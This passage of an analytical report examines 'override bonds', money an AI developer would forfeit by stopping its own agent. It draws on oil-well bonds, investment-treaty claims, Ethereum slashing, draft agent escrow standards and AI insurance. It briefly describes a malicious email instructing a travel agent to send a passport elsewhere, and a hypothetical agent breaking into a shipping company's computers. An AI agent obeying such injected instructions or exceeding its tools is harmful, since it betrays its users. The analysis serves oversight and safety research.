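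A developer's parent company could guarantee its subsidiary's promises. The Nevada record suggests that this would help if the subsidiary was only a shell, but not if the whole group failed. As a bankruptcy lawyer puts it in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), "If the money is gone, the money is gone." An AI company short of cash might also cancel its supply contracts just when the group is failing.

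An operator can also sell a well before having to pay for its clean-up. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent changed operator in a typical year. Wells that earned little were the most likely to change hands, and they tended to go to companies that also earned little. According to NBER's summary of the work, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than idle wells that had not. Wells that went from a large company to a small one were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large companies had kept.

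Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small company with low costs can keep a poor well going after a large one would have closed it, and wells sold to small companies were more likely to remain in production. But that doesn't explain why wells that had already stopped producing remained unplugged. The pattern fits companies selling their clean-up duties to buyers that will never carry them out.

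A developer could do much the same by moving its purchasing agent and the supply contract to a subsidiary with no assets. This would be easier than selling a well because nothing physical has to move. The contract should therefore keep the original bond in place until the new owner has posted an equal one. The supplier should also ask for notice of any sale of the agent or the model behind it, since a new owner may gain much more from cancelling.

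### Governments that owe investors for changing the rules

Thousands of investment treaties allow a foreign company to claim compensation from a government before a panel of arbitrators. The panels usually award money and leave the disputed law in place. A government considering a new safety rule, like a developer with a dangerous agent, therefore risks having to pay if it acts to protect the public, and can avoid that risk by holding back. The compensation is roughly the investor's loss, whereas an override bond includes an extra amount as a deterrent.

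The tobacco company Philip Morris brought two such claims in 2010 and 2011. One was against Uruguay, which had required health warnings on 80 per cent of each cigarette pack, and the other was against Australia, which was replacing branded packs with plain ones. Carolina Moehlecke (2020) found that while the claims were pending, other governments were slower to adopt the kinds of packaging rule that Philip Morris had challenged. Moehlecke describes the resulting challenge to state sovereignty as limited.

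In February 2013, New Zealand's government announced that it would introduce plain packaging, but only after seeing how the legal challenges to Australia's law turned out. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after arbitrators had dismissed the claim against Australia. Britain and Ireland passed their laws in March 2015, without waiting for that decision.

Compensation was only one reason to delay. Several countries were challenging Australia's law at the World Trade Organization, which does not award damages to companies, and some governments may have wanted evidence that plain packs reduce smoking. The tobacco cases therefore don't isolate the effect of money, but they do suggest that an unresolved claim can slow a protective measure even if the government eventually wins. Although Australia won, it spent roughly A$24 million on its defence and recovered about half.

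Not knowing whether they will have to pay may matter to developers as much as the amount. If the first dispute over a safety override takes four years to resolve, other developers will face that uncertainty the whole time. A panel that decides quickly and publishes its reasons would make them somewhat less hesitant to carry out safety overrides.

### How much governments might owe, and what they have done

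Kyla Tienhaara, Rachel Thrasher and colleagues (2022) estimated what governments could owe if they stopped oil and gas projects to limit climate change. They identified projects whose owners had treaty protection and measured possible claims by the projects' expected future profits. The total was as much as $340 billion, slightly more than the world's public spending on climate measures in 2020.

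That figure measures potential liability, assuming that governments cancel the projects, every owner sues, and the arbitrators award all the expected profits. A government deciding whether to act would weight it by the chance of losing. Even an accurate estimate of the liability wouldn't show how many governments would change their plans because of it.

Past awards make the threat plausible. Lea Di Salvatore (2021) found that fossil fuel investors had won most of the cases that arbitrators decided on the merits, with awards averaging over $600 million. But many of these disputes were about taxes, contracts or nationalisation, so they are weak evidence of what a safety rule would cost.

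Researchers looking for evidence of changed decisions have relied heavily on what ministers say. New Zealand's climate minister said in 2021 that full membership of an alliance to phase out oil and gas would have brought the country into conflict with investor claims. Denmark's climate minister said that ending North Sea production well before 2050 would have required very expensive compensation. David Boyd, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, argued in a 2023 report that treaties were holding back climate policy more widely. The ministers' statements are useful because ministers rarely admit to being deterred, but a government that wants to keep its oil revenue may also use a treaty as an excuse.

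Studies of officials give mixed results. Christine Côté (2014) looked for a chill in health, safety and environmental regulation and found little sign of one. Canadian regulators told Côté that they knew or thought little about investment disputes. But Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott (2016) interviewed officials in Ontario and found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to account for trade and investment law. Both findings can be true, because the lawyers who vet a proposal may worry about a treaty that its drafters have never read. Tarald Berge and Axel Berger (2021) found that the effect of investment claims on environmental regulation depended on the capacity of a country's bureaucracy.

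This suggests that a financial penalty affects a decision only if the people deciding know about the penalty and care about it. A developer's finance department will know about a $3 million bond, so a bond might deter a company more reliably than a treaty deters a ministry. But the developer could avoid this deterrent by leaving the decision to stop an agent to staff who aren't responsible for its contracts and can't see the list of bonds.

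Some governments went ahead with their policies despite the risk of compensation claims. In 2019, the Netherlands passed a law banning coal-fired power from 2030. The energy company RWE claimed €1.4 billion, but the Dutch kept the ban and RWE later withdrew its claim. Italy refused an offshore oil project after banning drilling near its coast. In 2022, arbitrators ordered it to pay the company, Rockhopper, €190 million plus interest, but another panel annulled the award in 2025. Italy had left the treaty before Rockhopper filed its claim, but the treaty protected existing investments for another 20 years. A developer would likewise still be bound if it discovered after signing that its bonds had no exception for safety.

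Germany agreed to pay two companies €4.35 billion for closing their lignite power plants, and the companies gave up their legal claims in return. This resembles a release from a supplier, except that the government had years to negotiate and was closing the plants gradually.

### How tribunals have applied safety exceptions

Many newer treaties include terms meant to protect safety measures. Some copy a clause from trade law that allows measures necessary to protect life or health. Under the United States' model treaty, a non-discriminatory rule that protects health, safety or the environment does not count as indirect expropriation (a rule so damaging that it amounts to taking the investor's property), except in rare circumstances. A trade agreement among Pacific countries goes further by letting a government block investors' claims against tobacco controls.

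Uruguay won without such a clause, and Philip Morris had to pay $7 million towards the country's costs. In 2016, the tribunal held that a state may regulate in good faith to protect public health, and accepted that Uruguay could rely on international evidence about smoking without conducting its own studies. One arbitrator dissented on Uruguay's rule limiting each brand to a single version. The majority's approach resembles judging a safety override by the warning the developer had at the time.

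An explicit exception can offer less protection than it seems to. Colombia stopped the Canadian company Eco Oro from mining in high-altitude wetlands that supply drinking water. Under Colombia's trade agreement with Canada, the investment chapter does not prevent a government from taking measures necessary to protect the environment. In 2021, a majority of the arbitration tribunal decided that Colombia was free to take the measure but could still owe compensation. Canada had argued that no compensation should be owed for a measure covered by the exception. The tribunal awarded Eco Oro no money in 2024 because the company had not proved its loss, but by then Colombia had been defending the claim for more than seven years.

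A contract providing only that "nothing prevents the developer from stopping its agent for safety" could fail in the same way, because the dispute would be about the bond, which that wording doesn't address. The clause should state either that the developer forfeits nothing for a qualifying safety override or exactly how much it still owes.

Tribunals can also disagree about the same emergency. During its economic collapse in 2001 and 2002, Argentina froze gas companies' tariffs and converted them to a falling currency. Its treaty with the United States permitted measures necessary for public order and essential security. One tribunal rejected this defence in 2005 and awarded the American company CMS $133 million. A second tribunal, which shared an arbitrator with the first, accepted it in 2006 in a claim by LG&E and excused Argentina for about 17 months of the crisis.

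One of the CMS tribunal's reasons was that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. The same issue would often arise with AI agents, because a developer that has to stop its agent has usually trained or tested it badly. Refusing to return the bond in those cases would punish careless testing, but it would also give the careless developer a reason to leave a dangerous agent running. It would be safer to return the bond when the developer stops the agent, and to charge separately for poor testing whether or not the developer stopped the agent in time.

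### Comparing the records with an override bond

| | Well and mine clean-up bonds | Investment treaties | Override bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The operator, or its surety | Taxpayers | The developer |
| Who decides | The operator | Ministers and legislators | The developer's managers or incident staff |
| When the money leaves the payer's control | Before drilling, if it posts cash | After an award, if at all | Before the promise takes effect |
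| How visible a breach is | An inspector can find an unplugged well, but the owner may call it idle for years | A new law is public | A missed order is visible, but the reason may not be |
| Who suffers if the payment is too small | Neighbours and taxpayers | The investor | The supplier |
| Who suffers if it is too large | Small operators that cannot afford it | The public, if a useful rule comes late | Outsiders, if a dangerous agent keeps running |

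The person who decides rarely pays personally in any of these cases, but government officials are the furthest removed from the payment. A minister who adopts a popular health rule may win votes while a later government pays the award. A company's managers answer for its profits every quarter, so they may be more sensitive to a forfeiture of the same relative size. A developer that cares about its reputation for safety can also gain public approval from an override, but only if the public hears about it.

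The treaty evidence also applies less fully to developers because they can hide their reasons for a shutdown. A large bond might therefore lead to fewer honest explanations even when it doesn't lead to fewer shutdowns. Studies of public laws would never detect this effect, because a government can't reduce its expected bill by hiding a decision such as a ban on branded cigarette packs.

The difference in speed is harder to allow for. New Zealand's wait for a ruling delayed its plain-packaging law by years, during which people kept smoking from branded packs. A developer may have only minutes to act. The treaty record offers some evidence that liability can delay protective action by officials who have time to take legal advice, but none on how an engineer would respond to an ambiguous alert with a $3 million bond at stake.

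## Current practice: bonds and insurance for AI agents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public example of an AI developer posting money that it would lose by overriding its own agent. A private supply contract could contain such a term without outsiders knowing. The closest public arrangements are deposits held by blockchain programs and insurance for businesses that use agents. Most of these deal with agents that fail, so applying them to a developer that switches off a working agent takes some interpretation.

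### How Ethereum takes a deposit

Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, has used slashing since 2020. Computers called validators propose new blocks of transactions and vote on them. To run a validator, an operator sends at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, to a deposit contract. To get the money back, the operator must join a queue and then wait, which gives others time to report misconduct.

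A validator signs its proposals and votes with a private key. The rules forbid it from signing two different blocks for the same time slot, or two conflicting votes. Anyone who finds such a pair can send both messages to the network. Another validator includes them in a block, the other computers check the signatures, and the program deducts a penalty and expels the offender. This needs no court or witness, because the offender's own signatures prove the breach.

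Since an upgrade in 2025, the immediate penalty has been 1/4096 of the deposit. A second penalty follows about 18 days later and depends on how much other ether the network slashed around the same time. A validator that offends alone loses very little more, but if the offenders hold a third of all deposits, they lose all of theirs.

A similar rule would help when one bond backs many promises, because breaking ten at once would cost the developer more per promise than breaking one. But a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model also has to stop every agent that uses it at once, so the rule would impose the largest penalties on the widest safety shutdowns.

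By September 2025, Ethereum had slashed roughly 500 validators out of more than a million. Most of the known cases look like mistakes, such as running the same key on two machines. In February 2021, the company Staked had 75 validators slashed after misconfiguring its software. The low total is consistent with deterrence, but it also suggests that those who forfeit a well-designed bond may mostly be careless rather than dishonest.

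Blockchains penalise validators much less for going offline than for signing conflicting blocks. Ethereum deducts small amounts from an offline validator but doesn't slash it. On Cosmos, another network, the penalty is 5 per cent of the deposit for signing two conflicting blocks and 0.01 per cent for downtime, according to Chainscore Labs. Silence may only mean that a server has crashed. A missed order is also silence, and at the Cosmos rate for downtime, a developer with a $3 million bond would lose $300. An override bond needs a heavy penalty for silence, even though the cause can't be determined.

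### Draft standards for agents

*ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for Ethereum programs, describes public registries of agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks of their work. It doesn't cover payments, and it leaves slashing to whoever runs the checks. A supplier could look up an agent's record in these registries, but the agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a good record may pass to a new owner with different plans.

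A second draft, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), describes an escrow for paying for a single job. The client creates the job and names a provider, an evaluator and an expiry date. The client then deposits the price and can no longer withdraw it alone. When the provider submits the work, the evaluator either approves it, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the job expires without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

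If the purchasing agent paid for each month's parts this way, the developer could switch it off once an order was funded, and the supplier would still be paid if an independent evaluator approved the parts. But *ERC-8183* lets the client act as its own evaluator. A developer with that role could reject good parts, or shut its agent down after delivery and wait for the refund, and the draft provides no appeal.

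The supplier should also check who administers the program, because the published reference version lets an administrator replace the code. Even if the evaluator and administrator are honest, the escrow protects only orders that the developer has already funded. The $1 million of tooling depends on later orders, and funding a year of orders in advance would tie up far more money than a bond.

Under the core standard, the provider posts nothing, so at worst it doesn't get paid. In April 2026, a participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion presented an addition called AgentBond. An agent posts a bond from its own wallet before taking a job, and the program pays the bond to the client if the agent fails. AgentBond was running only on a test network, where the money has no value.

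### The nearest thing to an override bond

*ERC-8210*, another draft from 2026, describes how an agent can back a job with its own money. The agent deposits money in an account, then commits part of it to a particular job, names a beneficiary and sets an expiry date. It can't withdraw that part while the commitment lasts. If the job ends without delivery, the beneficiary files a claim with evidence, and a person or program called a resolver decides whether to approve it and for how much. After approval, anyone can trigger the payment.

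The account records committed and available money separately, so the same dollar cannot back two jobs. This solves one problem with a shared bond, which is that a developer can dilute the first client's protection by adding promises later.

The *ERC-8210* draft gives the example of a $10,000 data analysis that never arrives. A refund returns the price, but not what the client lost by counting on the analysis. Suppose a developer's agent sold that analysis and committed $30,000 to the job. If the developer switched the agent off to serve a better-paying customer, the job would expire and the client could file a claim. The draft doesn't mention overrides, but its trigger seems to cover this one because it depends only on whether the work arrived. By the same reasoning, the developer would also face a claim if it stopped the agent for safety reasons.

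The draft fits the purchasing agent's promise less well, because it covers sellers that don't deliver and the agent is a buyer that might stop ordering. The standard was also unfinished, and as of 5 July 2026 an editor had not yet accepted its text.

The resolver needs a reason to decide honestly. A contributor suggested that the first resolvers should each stake at least five times the largest claim they can decide. For a $3 million bond, a $15 million stake would cost $900,000 a year at the 6 per cent cost of capital used earlier, although one stake could support many claims. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion applied the usual condition on bond size to evaluators, who must stand to lose more from slashing than they could gain from corruption.

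Even an honest resolver can act only when a claim reaches it. In August, a critic in the *ERC-8210* discussion pointed out that colluding parties can bypass the claims process by avoiding the rejected or expired job that triggers it. If the evaluator is the developer's associate and approves worthless work, the job counts as complete and the client has no claim for failed delivery.

### Whether to pay the victim or burn the bond

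By the autumn, several people working on *ERC-8183* wanted providers to post bonds but disagreed about what should happen to a forfeited bond. Moonbeam, a company building an escrow and guarantee service on the standard, complained that the designs under discussion would burn the money, meaning that nobody receives it. Burning the bond punishes the provider but leaves the buyer with its loss. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) argues that the harmed party should receive the bond, but only up to the damage that an adjudicator finds, so that nobody profits from being wronged.

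The cap also weakens the deterrent. The developer in the supply example would forfeit only $1 million of its $3 million bond, which is half of what it gains by cancelling. Moonbeam's rule therefore gives much the same result as American penalty law. It would deter a provider that saves only a little by doing a bad job.

The same critic in the *ERC-8210* discussion, who also runs a system that issues signed decisions about payments, argued for burning slashed money. Paying it to a claimant, the critic wrote, funds "a bounty for manufacturing disputes". The critic was discussing the stakes of resolvers who judge badly, not the bonds of providers, but a supplier that could doctor its records would have the same incentive to manufacture disputes. The critic admitted that burning the money means nobody earns anything by watching for misconduct. Ethereum destroys slashed ether but pays a small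 reward to the validator that publishes the evidence.

The creator of Idios, a small system on another blockchain, explained in the *ERC-8183* discussion that a worker locks collateral for each job and may also keep a standing bond. If the arbitrators side with the client, the client gets its payment back and takes the collateral, while the system's treasury takes any standing bond. This is close to paying the supplier its $1 million loss and sending the other $2 million elsewhere. Because the treasury profits from rulings against workers, whoever controls it shouldn't choose the arbitrators.

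None of these designs has much of a track record. The creator of Idios first said that collateral had led to far fewer disputes, then withdrew the claim because the system was too small to give a meaningful dispute rate. Moonbeam, whose own escrow contracts were not yet running, relayed a participant's count of 12 requests for a ruling across 96,475 registered agents and concluded that people skip checks when checking is optional. Some of those agents may have had no disputes or no clients, but a bond that pays out only after someone requests a ruling could easily go uncollected.

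### Why a program can't read a motive

A blockchain program can establish that a payment is late by comparing the deadline with the current time and the payments it has received. A missed delivery of physical parts is harder to establish, because someone outside the program has to report it. The reason for a shutdown is harder still, because the evidence is in the developer's alerts, emails and price comparisons.

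An independent panel could examine those documents and sign its finding. The program could then check the signature but not whether the finding was right. Under the *ERC-8210* draft, it is already hard to settle an easier question, whether a failed payment was the agent's fault or a network fault. Participants proposed that outside specialists decide this and sign reports for the resolver to use.

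Developers would also need to know how earlier cases were decided, and existing systems record little about this. In Idios, a client opens a dispute by submitting only a job number, and arbitrators vote for one side without recording why. A developer reading those votes could not tell which warnings had justified stopping an agent.

A contract could make one kind of override provable in the same way as Ethereum's offences. Suppose the developer promises to buy a component from only one supplier and to sign every order with a registered key. Signed orders to two suppliers for the same month would contradict each other, and either supplier could submit them as proof. But the developer could evade this by signing the second order with a different key or having a subsidiary place it.

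### Contracts that block a breach

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) try to prevent breaches, since compensation cannot undo every harm. The parties write their agreement in a formal language. The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, which holds any escrow and is the agent's only route to the outside world. Before the agent can pay, book or send something, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with every clause of the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

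In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, must choose hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. If a malicious email contains an instruction to send the passport elsewhere, the agent can't prove that doing so complies with the contract, so the passport isn't sent. Once the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency €300 from escrow without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

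These remedies would do little for the supplier. A refund doesn't pay for tooling, and the proofs restrict what an agent does, so they don't help when a developer shuts its agent down. The contract then runs to its deadline. The parties could perhaps have the Airlock hold $3 million and pay it to the supplier if a month passes without an order, which would be an ordinary bond with a more reliable escrow holder.

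The parties no longer have to trust each other's agents, but they do have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the agent's tools do. Some clauses also require judgements that no formula can make, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. Such an expert could decide within minutes whether a shutdown was for safety. However, the developer would supply most of the evidence, and if it could run the same model with the same prompt, it could test different accounts of the shutdown until one produced the verdict it wanted.

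The Airlock may be more useful for reducing the danger itself. An agent whose only tools place orders with listed suppliers should not be able to break into a shipping company's computers, if the tool descriptions are accurate. The developer would then need fewer safety overrides. If an outside company hosts the Airlock, the contract should also specify how the developer can stop the agent quickly, whatever that costs the developer afterwards.

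*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a way to expose quiet retraining. Each agent would register a digital fingerprint of its design and weights, and any change to them would void its certificate until it passed new tests. A supplier could then see that the developer had changed the agent. But retraining an agent to fix a safety problem would also void its certificate.

Baxi would also cap the combined penalties on an agent's open contracts, with a higher cap for agents that follow constraints more reliably when tested under pressure. The cap is meant to limit what an unreliable agent can promise. It would also limit what the developer forfeits by stopping the agent, but it applies to each agent separately, not to all the agents on one model. The scheme accepts only tasks whose completion a machine can verify, so it cannot consider why a developer stopped its agent.

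### What insurers were offering in late 2026

In November 2026, the American insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. Cover starts on 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy covers an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, producing unsafe output or being manipulated. It may pay for the business's own losses and for claims by others, including those for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury and property damage.

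*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) gives three of Cowbell's examples of agent errors: a payments agent pays for cancelled orders, a quoting agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up charges, and a bookkeeping agent files tax returns with outdated rates. The article does not give the policy's limits or exclusions. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that states regulate its terms less and no state guarantee fund pays claims if the insurer fails.

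A developer might get more from an ordinary policy for technology companies. Cowbell (2025) advertises one with "expansive breach of contract coverage", including some obligations to customers. A retailer that licenses the purchasing agent is the developer's customer, but the parts supplier isn't. According to the brochure, coverage depends on the actual policy terms.

Harbor, a San Francisco startup that announced $10 million of funding in October, combines insurance with monitoring. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor lists every agent a company runs, blocks agent decisions that break the company's rules and insures the remaining risk. It reassesses an agent whenever the agent's model, tools or data change. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor as backing that remaining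 risk with its own money. If Harbor had only its $10 million of funding to draw on, three claims of $3 million each would nearly exhaust that money.

A supplier could use Harbor's records to help prove that the developer had altered its agent, but Harbor works for the developer and might not share them. Harbor's software could also block an order, which would break a promise even if no one at the developer had decided to cancel.

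Armilla, another specialist, offers AI vendors a guarantee, backed by a group of reinsurers, that their products will perform, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. This looks more like a bond than the other products do, because the vendor makes the promise and outside money supports it.

The published descriptions of these products do not mention a developer deliberately overriding its agent, so the answers in the table are inferences. The full policy wording could change them.

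| Product | Would it pay the supplier after a cancellation for profit? | Would it pay after a safety override? |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbell's AI policy | Probably not, because the agent worked as intended and lost orders are not among the listed claims | It may pay to isolate the agent, but probably not for the supplier's lost orders |
| Cowbell's technology policy | Doubtful, because the supplier is not a customer and the breach is deliberate | Unclear, because the developer still chose to stop the orders |
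| Harbor's insurance | Probably not, because Harbor insures companies against agents that fail or cause a loss | Possibly, if the policy treats the missed orders as a result of the agent's failure |
| Armilla's guarantee | Probably not, because the product still performs | Possibly for the vendor's customer, if the danger counts as poor performance |

California's bar on insuring wilful acts could block payment for the cases in the first column, even if a policy's wording seemed to allow it. A supplier that wants protection from the developer's decisions would do better with its own insurance or a surety bond.

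### AI exclusions and the decision to stop an agent

Some other insurers were narrowing their cover for AI in 2026 renewals, according to the law firm Fenwick, often through definitions, endorsements or application questions instead of one obvious exclusion. Some declined AI risks altogether or charged more for them. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, presents Cowbell's policy as covering situations that standard policies leave out as these exclusions spread.

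The exclusions make little difference to the supplier's claim, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel, and would rarely have paid for cancelled orders. The exclusions matter more to outsiders whom an agent harms, and to the developer's decision about when to stop the agent.

In the break-in example, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm stops the agent only for harms above $12 million. If a liability policy pays three quarters of the developer's share, the developer bears about 6 per cent of the harm, and the threshold rises to $48 million. If the policy excludes such harm, the threshold stays at $12 million. Liability insurance that covers the damage but not the forfeited bond can therefore make a dangerous agent more likely to keep running.

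Insurers can limit this effect. Many policies exclude damage that the customer expected or intended, which could include break-ins that the developer knew about and allowed to continue. This exclusion helps less when the developer has only an ambiguous warning. An insurer can also charge more after a claim or require monitoring, as Harbor does.

The insurer also has a reason to help pay for a safety override. If the break-ins would cause $20 million of damage, the developer's share is $5 million, of which the policy would pay $3.75 million. The developer would bear only the remaining $1.25 million, so it would not give up a $3 million bond to prevent the break-ins. If the insurer offered $2 million towards the forfeiture, the developer would lose only $1 million by stopping the agent, and the insurer would save $1.75 million. Cowbell's cover for isolating a faulty agent is a limited form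 of such help, but it would have to extend to the bond to change this developer's decision.
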